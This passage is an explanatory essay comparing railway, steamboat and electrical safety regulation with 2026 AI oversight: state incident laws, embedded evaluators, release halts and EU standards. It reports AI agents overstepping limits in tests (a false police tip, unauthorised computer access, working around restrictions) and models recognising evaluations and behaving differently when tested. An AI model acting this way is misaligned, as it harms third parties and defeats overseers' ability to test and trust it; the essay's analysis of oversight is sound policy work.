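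Inspection was still unreliable after this. In June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York, and more than a thousand people died. A federal inspector had passed the ship about six weeks earlier, although its life preservers had rotted and its fire hose burst as soon as the crew turned on the water.

### State reporting laws for AI

Three American states have started to build something similar for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also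 protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits begin only in 2028.

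The published frameworks are somewhat vague, as the Steamboat Act of 1838 was, because each developer largely chooses its own tests and thresholds. An official can check whether a company has kept its promises, but cannot easily compare it with a competitor that promised something else. The three states could also develop different practices, as the steamboat inspectors did, although the states' laws are similar in many respects and apply to only a handful of companies.

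A bigger limitation is the narrow definition of an incident. California's definition includes theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Most near misses fall outside it. American telephone companies, by contrast, must report large outages even if nobody is hurt. California will publish only an anonymised annual summary of the reports, starting in 2027. The act also does not give the emergency office an inspector's right to enter a company and question its staff.

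### Assessors inside the companies

For now, access depends on agreements between developers and outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that an outsider could examine it and publish conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace.

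The terms of publication matter as much as the access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes these terms. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

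OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. By involving more organisations, OpenAI depends less on one group's judgment. Anthropic has given one organisation broader access, while its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. "Confidential information" seems a looser ground for redaction than a fixed list of categories.

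A fixed list may not protect much in practice, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had described three weeks earlier, perhaps because the two sides had agreed the terms separately. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose, a legitimate one, was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, whereas a Victorian engineer who doubted Tyler's report on Clayton Tunnel could read the evidence for it.

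Before the October announcement, SE Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges's reasons were that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that some METR employees had close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had disclosed these ties and that it worked from a research centre that hosted AI company staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

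The published work partly answers this criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please the company would probably have left that out. The objection that the assessors' authority can be revoked is harder to answer. The railway inspectors could not compel companies to change either, but no railway could dismiss them. Illinois's audits may eventually reduce this problem somewhat, because a developer that falls out with its auditor will still need an audit.

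### The power to delay a release

The closest American counterpart to the power of 1842 is nominally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, but said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

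The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, even after its release. The Board of Trade had less power, since it could postpone the opening of a railway line but had no comparable power over a line already carrying passengers. The order worked because Anthropic could switch off the model, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

The Board's procedure was better in other ways. Each order had to be based on an inspector's finding of danger, the company had to receive the report, and the order lapsed after a month. Export controls, by contrast, exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries rather than to certify that a product is safe, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework. If a developer does not know why the government stopped a model, it cannot easily make the next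 one safer, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was technical or political.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and invited the police to get in touch. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story reprinted by 102.5 The Bone. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

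Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police then found the tip in their records. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

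Anthropic took 72 days to notice what had happened and another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline would have affected only those nine days, because it generally runs from when the developer learns of the incident. Nine days is within California's 15-day limit but exceeds New York's 72-hour limit. Neither limit would probably have applied, though, since nobody was injured and a false tip is far less serious than a catastrophe. Even if New York's had applied, the police would have heard about the tip only about six days sooner.

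The procedure failed before its first step because the police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip, but neither knew what it was. A railway company did not need to search for a collision in a tunnel, and if it had kept quiet, the passengers and newspapers would have told the Board of Trade. The police, however, had no reason to suspect an AI model, and only Anthropic could connect the message with a test. A duty to notify does little in cases like this unless developers also have a duty to look for incidents. They could meet that second duty by checking, within days, a sample of what their agents do on live websites, or by making an agent identify itself in any form it submits.

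The later steps were weak as well, although they caused none of the delay. No outside body had access at the time or held an inquiry. Anthropic, the company whose test had gone wrong, gave the public account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It grouped several incidents into four types, including one in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and judged that they had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations concerned, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to check. The police department confirmed the facts of its own case, but for most of the others the company is the only source.

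The company also wrote its own recommendations. It said it was changing its training to reduce what it calls "persistence", when Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes most of the incidents but does not fit the false tip well, because the model had no restriction to work around. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported a change that was probably more relevant, that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Philadelphia officials also met company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). Nobody outside the company has a legal duty to check in a year whether web access is still cut off.

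### From the last error to the common cause

An investigation of a single accident tends to stop at the person who made the final mistake. American figures for 1892 attributed 271 of 460 railway workers' deaths in accidents (59 per cent) to "operating negligence". McDonald questions this classification because the country had no uniform system for reporting or investigating accidents. The finding also suited the companies, because replacing a careless brakeman cost less than replacing a signalling system.

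The ICC found different causes once it could compare many accidents. In its 1904 annual report, it identified long working hours as a major cause. A single collision might be attributed to an engine driver missing a signal, but across many collisions, the drivers who missed signals had often been on duty for a very long time. Railways kept crews on duty longest at harvest time, when traffic was heaviest, and opposed limits because of the cost. The problem was at least partly structural, because a company that shortened its shifts alone would have borne an expense that its competitors avoided. Congress limited train crews to 16 consecutive hours in 1907.

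As in Britain, the inspectors understood the problem long before anyone could make every company act on it. The ICC urged Congress to require block signals in 1903, and a board of experts tested signals and train controls for five years before agreeing in 1912. The ICC did not order railways to install automatic train control until 1922, when it required 49 of them to do so on busy lines. It gained general power over signals in 1937.

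AI developers can search far more records than railway inspectors could. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

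The fourth incident is good evidence for outside access, even though METR did not find it, because the company noticed a gap in its own search when it had to hand over a complete set of records. Comparing the incidents also revealed a common cause. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where Claude had been told that it had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it. Someone who saw only one report might have thought the model's behaviour was the whole problem.

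That cause is still local by the one-agent test, because the partner could correct its configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard, an automatic monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a human when the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This monitor might well have stopped these four incidents, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because the model in that test was supposed to be on the internet.

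Incidents at other companies suggest a more general problem. 102.5 The Bone reports an allegation that an OpenAI agent entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test at around the same time, and Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Perhaps developers are all training agents to finish tasks by almost any means, or competition is pushing them to test on live systems before their safeguards are ready. Either cause would be structural if a developer that changed its practices alone would fall behind its competitors. But similar accidents can also come from separate mistakes, and each company currently chooses which incidents to publish and how to classify them. The ICC could see that tired crews were a national problem because every railway had to report to it, on the same form after 1910. No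 American agency yet receives comparable reports of AI near misses from every frontier developer.

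## Writing technical standards

The simplest job of a technical standard is to get everyone to count the same things, as American railways had to in their accident reports. A safety standard takes more steps. Someone measures a hazard, such as the heat of an overloaded wire. Engineers define a test that gives the same result in any competent laboratory, and a committee decides what result a product must achieve. A laboratory then certifies the products that pass, often by letting the maker print a mark on them. Compliance is voluntary until a buyer, an insurer or a law requires the mark.

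American electricity went through these steps between 1881 and about 1906, but it began with one of the last, when insurers demanded compliance with rules that nobody could yet properly test.

### Fire insurers and electric wires

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's fire insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". By the end of that year New England had had at least 23 electrical fires, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. Despite Edison's assurance, the insurers adopted a short list of rules on 19 October, reprinted as the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. The first rule required every wire to have 50 per cent more conductivity than its lamps needed. For a given current, the heat a wire produces is proportional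 to its resistance. Raising the conductivity by half cuts the resistance to two-thirds, so a wire that met the rule produced a third less heat for the same lamps.

Other rules required two coats of "approved" insulation and set minimum distances between wires of two and a half inches for incandescent lamps and eight inches for arc lights, which ran at much higher voltages. The rules did not include a test for insulation, so "approved" probably meant whatever an insurer's inspector would accept. The generous margin in the first rule helped make up for the lack of a test. The insurers also said that they might add to the standard later.

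No law required anyone to follow these rules, but an owner who ignored them could expect to pay more for fire insurance or go without it. In May 1883, Edison asked the New York Board of Fire Underwriters for a copy of the form it used to approve a company's wiring (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters*).

Other organisations wrote their own rules, and PASS National counts more than five nationally recognised electrical standards by the end of the century. Manufacturers and electricians could not easily satisfy all of them. The National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules' *Joint Conference of Electrical, Insurance and Allied Interests* records that engineers, insurers, street railways and telegraph companies sent delegates to New York in March 1896 to agree on one code. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, a trade magazine's history, quotes a warning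 from the minutes that costly requirements would "stagnate the whole business", as the Board of Trade's rules supposedly had in London. The speaker argued that if nobody took the risk of putting up wired buildings, there would be no money for premiums. Insurers were unusually good arbiters because they lost money when rules were too lax and customers when rules were too strict.

The organisers sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The delegates then voted unanimously to recommend the resulting code. The insurers' national association adopted it in place of its own rules, and it became the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897.

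One of the insurers' delegates, William Henry Merrill, had already begun to supply the missing tests. Merrill was an electrical inspector who had worked on the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. With two employees, $350 of equipment and backing from two regional insurers' organisations, he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station and ran its first test on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* reports that the product was an asbestos paper whose manufacturer claimed it would neither absorb water nor burn. The laboratory later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

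A supplement to the code's 1899 edition connected it to the tests by listing approved fittings, with an instruction to electricians not to use any others. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, advised owners to include both the code and the insurers' list of approved fittings in every contract for electrical work. They revised the list quarterly and offered special approval for reliable devices not yet on it, so the inventor of a better switch did not have to wait for the next edition of the code. In 1906 Merrill introduced a label that ordinary buyers could recognise. By 1923 more than six million fire extinguishers carried it, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, and UL's marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year.

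Cities wrote the code into their building ordinances, and states followed. It still has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. Every American state now applies some version, though different places use different editions. The 2020 edition has nearly 900 pages, according to *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA).

It is hard to say how many fires the code prevented. No national count of electrical fires seems to exist for the years around 1897, and a raw count would mislead anyway because the number of wired buildings grew so quickly. UL counts the products it marks, not the lives saved. Tens of thousands of American home fires a year are still attributed to electrical equipment, though the country has far more of it now. The case for the code rests partly on physics, since thicker wires run cooler, and partly on the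 insurers' support for testing and inspection. They kept up that support for decades, which they probably would not have done if the work had failed to reduce their losses.

The wiring code addressed both bad wiring in individual buildings and the competitive pressure that discouraged careful work. A contractor who used thicker wire than competitors would have lost work to cheaper bids, because customers could not see the difference behind the plaster. Once the insurers set the same requirements for every contractor, careful work no longer put a firm at a disadvantage.

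### The war over alternating current

Edison's company sold direct current, which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts, and ran its New York mains underground. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage to about 1,000 volts for transmission and lower it at the customer's building, so one power station could serve a much larger area.

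From 1888 Edison and his allies argued that alternating current was too dangerous to allow. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who used Edison's laboratory for his experiments, killed dogs with alternating current in public and campaigned for a legal limit of 300 volts. That limit would not have affected Edison's system but would have made Westinghouse's uneconomic. Gas companies also encouraged public fear of electric wires, although gas lighting caused more fires and deaths.

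The overhead wires that filled New York's streets were a real hazard. Many were badly insulated, and a high-voltage line that touched a telegraph wire could make it deadly. The state had ordered the wires underground in 1884, but the companies delayed and went to court. On 11 October 1889 a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, touched a live wire and died above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan. Edison responded in the *North American Review* that burying the wires would only transfer the deaths to manholes, houses, shops and offices. He wanted to prohibit alternating current. Westinghouse replied in the same journal with figures for deaths in New York in 1888: 64 from streetcars, 55 from omnibuses and wagons, 23 from gas and five from electricity.

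Edison and Westinghouse each chose the evidence that suited them. Edison had a point, since alternating current at ordinary frequencies disturbs the heart more easily than direct current of the same voltage. But many arc lights ran on direct current at thousands of volts, which could also kill. Westinghouse's comparison did not account for how few people used electric light at the time.

The city's remedy favoured neither side. After a court lifted an injunction in December 1889, workers cut down dangerous wires and poles, and much of New York relied on gaslight and candles at the new year. The companies then moved their cables underground. Edison's campaign failed, largely because alternating current was cheaper over long distances, and his company soon merged into General Electric, which sold both kinds of system. The National Electrical Code later classified systems by voltage and permitted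 both kinds of current.

AI developers have similar motives. A company that keeps its weights private benefits from strict rules on publishing weights, and one that publishes them benefits from alarm about a few firms controlling the technology. Either may be right about the danger. Regulators can test a proposed rule by asking whether it would remove the hazard or mainly shut out a competitor. Brown's voltage limit would have done little about a badly insulated arc-light wire carrying direct current, whereas burying the wires dealt with the danger from both direct and alternating current.

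### Agreement at borders

Governments agreed on compatibility across borders long before they agreed on safety. In the 1840s, a clerk at the frontier often had to write down a telegram and hand it to a clerk from the neighbouring country, who sent it on over a separate line. Prussia and Austria agreed to link their lines in 1849, and the next year they formed a union with Bavaria and Saxony. In 1865, delegates from twenty European states met in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union. They agreed to use Morse code on international lines and to follow common rules for charges and accounts.

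Engineers founded the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in London in 1906, and its early work also served trade. Buyers could not easily compare a British motor with a German one if their makers measured power differently, so the IEC first worked on the names, units and ratings of electrical machines. It took more than half a century to produce a common safety standard for wiring in buildings.

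Incentives explain most of this difference. When two countries' telegraph systems did not match, both lost time and money on every message, so both gained as soon as they agreed on a standard. A country that later departed from the agreement would have cut itself off, so the agreement needed little policing. Governments also controlled most European telegraphs, so a few officials could commit a whole network. Under a safety standard, the manufacturer pays for thicker insulation, but other people benefit from the lower risk of fire. Cheating saves the manufacturer money and may go unnoticed for years, so a safety agreement also needs inspectors, and states are reluctant to accept one another's inspectors.

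But the need for compatibility does not guarantee agreement. Countries had installed millions of incompatible sockets before the IEC tried to introduce a universal plug, and travellers still carry adaptors. The telegraph delegates had the advantage of meeting while their networks were small.

AI seems to be following the same pattern. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside data and tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months, although no government asked them to. No common safety test has spread among the developers as quickly. Trade also motivates governments. China has published 15 of its national AI standards in foreign languages, including Khmer, to help its companies sell abroad, according to 新京报's *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026). Chinese officials also announced that the EU had adopted an international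 standard on AI data quality that China had led in drafting.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and finds that firms are unsure which ones to follow. American electricians also complained that they did not know which codes to follow, though they had far fewer to choose from.

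### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, relies on standards for technical detail. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applicants or scores exams. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into standards. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

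The European Commission told the EU's ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as complying with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law's general words require. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, therefore describes standards as the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

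Most of the standards are late. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Missed |
| The same, after an extension | August 2025 | Missed |
| The same, new target | End of 2026 | One listed by October 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
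| Power to fine general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Met |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The August 2025 deadline was already unrealistic when the Commission formally set it in June. CEN and CENELEC had said two months earlier that the standards would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the breadth of the work, a shortage of resources and the need for consensus in one of Europe's largest standards committees. The committee also had no international model to copy for some of the Act's requirements.

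In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they cut the number of stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to CMS, a law firm. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to gain legal force. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026).

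Five years from a new committee to a first standard is not slow compared with electricity, where the national code came sixteen years after New York's rules. But New York's insurers had a usable page of rules within months of Edison's letter and improved it later, while Europe's companies have spent most of those five years without a standard they could rely on.

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards were missing. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real because they delay the rules without reducing the excessive demands on high-risk systems. Civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Postponement makes sense if the standards arrive in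 time for companies to use them, but after two missed deadlines that is uncertain.

General-purpose models are even further from having standards. The Act's obligations for their providers have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for these models. It points providers to a code of practice instead. Most leading developers signed the code, though Meta refused. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but does not give it the presumption of conformity.

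The code mainly covers how a company organises its work. For example, one commitment requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. This commitment was unclear enough that a study of how to interpret it, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), appeared more than a year after the code. Developers also set their own levels of acceptable risk. In these respects the code resembles the rules of 1881, which were available early but left much to an inspector's judgment. The Commission has started to make such judgments. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

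### A management standard and a testing centre

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2023. A company can obtain a certificate under it for having policies on AI, people responsible for them and regular reviews, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

The Commission considered using the ISO standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management but ruled it unsuitable because the two define risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company will tend to think of its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. If a hiring tool unfairly rejected older applicants and nobody complained, the company might see little risk to its objectives even though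 the applicants had been harmed.

The United States relies on voluntary standards and testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to develop guidelines for safe AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute as CAISI and directed it towards voluntary standards and tests for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI has a laboratory, as Merrill did, and can examine models under agreements with developers. But it does not issue a mark that buyers or insurers demand, and it lacks the power insurers had to insist on test results.

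### Whether AI hazards can be measured

The electrical precedent depends on laboratories being able to measure a hazard repeatably. Under the Commission's checklist for standards, tests must likewise be reproducible and written clearly enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Measuring how hot a wire gets easily meets this requirement, because two laboratories that pass the same current through it in the same conditions will record almost the same temperature, and will do so again a year later.

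Some AI hazards can be measured with nearly repeatable tests. For many years, NIST has run face-recognition systems on fixed sets of photographs and counted the false matches. General-purpose models are harder to test because their answers vary between attempts, and sometimes with small changes in the wording of a prompt. Testers can partly deal with this by running many trials and recording the exact prompts and model version.

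More trials do not help if the model recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On their measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time if shown one test and one real case, compared with 92 per cent for people. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

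That February, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 described how this affected one assessor, Apollo Research, which examined early versions of the model and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Some evidence also suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it misbehaved somewhat more often, though such interventions can disturb a model in other ways. Still, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, every laboratory could repeat the test and obtain the same good result, but that result would not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use.

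Car emissions tests had a similar problem. Volkswagen sold about eleven million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by fitting instruments to cars and driving them, and the EU later added road tests to its laboratory ones. The comparable step for AI would be to sample what models do in real use, with safeguards for users' privacy, and to build tests from those records so that the tests are harder to recognise. Regulators could not simply copy the remedy for cars, because it relied on investigators finding software that Volkswagen's engineers had written deliberately and ordering its removal. Nobody programmed AI models to recognise tests, and developers do not yet know how to remove the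 ability reliably.

The problem is also worse for some measurements than for others. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in a capability test, that is clear evidence that it can do the task. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may have performed below its ability or the testers may have prompted it badly. Tests of how a model tends to behave are the most vulnerable, because a model might behave well only in situations it classifies as likely tests.

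For now, the most promising standards may be those that do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. An auditor can check how well a company protects its weights, whether it keeps complete logs, and how quickly it can shut down a faulty agent. Although the insurers of 1881 could not calculate the probability of a fire, they similarly specified a distance between wires that anyone could check with a ruler.

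### Who sits on the committee

Even when harm can be measured reliably, a standards committee still has to decide how much of it is acceptable. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring system wrongly rejects women than men, but how large a gap an employer may tolerate is a question about rights. Critics doubt that standards committees have the expertise to answer it, and suspect that companies will use the technical discussion to get weaker rules.

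Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group counted corporate and consultancy interests as 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members, academics as 16 per cent and civil society as 9 per cent (*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*). The Commission replied that the work requires industrial expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

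The two counts are closer than the argument makes them seem, since the group itself counts 45 per cent of members as non-corporate. A consultant might call themselves independent in a survey while the campaigners count them as corporate. Outsiders cannot check this, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each person. The AI Standards Hub noted that, until the first drafts were open for public comment, people needed insider access to meetings to follow the work.

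The Commission answers criticism about participation better than criticism about secrecy. Consumer and trade union organisations take part in the committee, along with Equinet, a network of equality bodies. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management. The EU pays about €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation and €366,000 to the trade union one, though these sums cover their work on all standards. The Commission admits that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. It also notes that Parliament and member states can object to a listed standard.

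The Commission opposes giving access to minutes and working papers, arguing that drafts have no legal effect and that disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. That is a weak reason to hide who the experts work for, because drafters make the important choices before a standard takes legal effect. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more open drafting in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

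## Making safety equipment compulsory

A well-wired house was safer even if the neighbours had not rewired theirs, so fire insurers could enforce their code one building at a time. Some safety equipment, such as the automatic coupler, does little until other people have it too. The coupler locks two railway wagons together when they touch, so nobody has to stand between them. But American goods trains mixed several companies' wagons. A wagon with the new coupler still needed a man beside it if the next wagon had the old one, so the first company to pay for new couplers gained very little safety.

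### The lone adopter

Suppose that two railways, A and B, constantly exchange wagons, and that fitting couplers costs each of them 2 units of money. If both fit them, each gains 5 from fewer injuries and quicker work, or 3 after the cost. If only one does, neither benefits. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B fits couplers | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A fits couplers | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
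| A does not | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both railways do best if both fit couplers. But if neither has them, neither gains by fitting them alone, so both can go without for years. If A thinks B will fit couplers with probability p, fitting them is worth 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, to A, which is positive only when p is above 0.4. A law with a credible deadline pushes p close to 1, and most companies then comply out of self-interest.

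Equipment that only costs money is a harder case. Suppose a railway that doesn't buy the equipment can undercut a rival that does, and so gains 4 instead of 0. A now does better by not buying, whatever B does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if B buys and 0 rather than −2 if B doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier case, where trusting B would help, an assurance game. A penalty of more than 1 will keep two compliant railways compliant, but a railway that expects its rival to ignore the law will comply only if the penalty is more than 2.

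### American couplers before the law

In the 1860s most American railway wagons had link-and-pin couplers, which joined two wagons with an iron loop held by a pin in a socket at the end of each. A worker stood between the wagons as they came together, guided the loop into place and dropped the pin. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, mangled hands and missing fingers were signs of an experienced man. McDonald reports that in 1893 one in nine trainmen (the crews who worked on moving trains) was injured and one in 115 died.

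Inventors offered many automatic couplers. By 1879, Eli Janney, a shop clerk, had patented one that closed like two hands with their fingertips hooked together. Some states then passed laws requiring automatic couplers. McChord (1913), an ICC commissioner, judged in his address *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* that these laws had made things worse. Different states ended up with different types, and wagons crossed state lines every day.

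The Master Car Builders' Association, a body of railway engineers founded in 1867, tested the competing coupler designs. In 1888 it obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights on Janney's type, which became the standard. Without the waiver, a common standard would have given one patent holder the whole market.

This settled which coupler to buy, but a railway still had reason to wait for the others. By McChord's figures, about 300,000 of the 1.3 million vehicles on American railways (23 per cent) had automatic couplers in 1893, five years after the standard. If vehicles had mixed at random, only about one joint in nineteen would have had automatic couplers on both sides. The real proportion was probably higher, because a railway could keep its equipped wagons together. The historian Mark Aldrich notes that railways began to install couplers and air brakes after 1888 because they raised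 productivity as well as safety, so the payoffs were closer to those in the table above than to those in the harder case.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act, became U.S. law on 2 March 1893. From January 1898 it required wagons on interstate railways to have couplers that locked on impact and that a worker could release without going between the wagons. Each train also needed enough power brakes for the driver to control its speed from the engine. Until then, brakemen had worked hand brakes from the tops of moving wagons. The penalty was $100 for each violation.

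Congress changed the railways' incentives in other ways too. It placed the duty on the railway that hauled a wagon, whoever owned it, so a private owner who kept the old couplers would soon find nobody to carry the goods. A railway with enough power brakes could also refuse wagons from connecting lines that lacked matching ones, which gave early adopters an advantage where previously they had only borne the cost.

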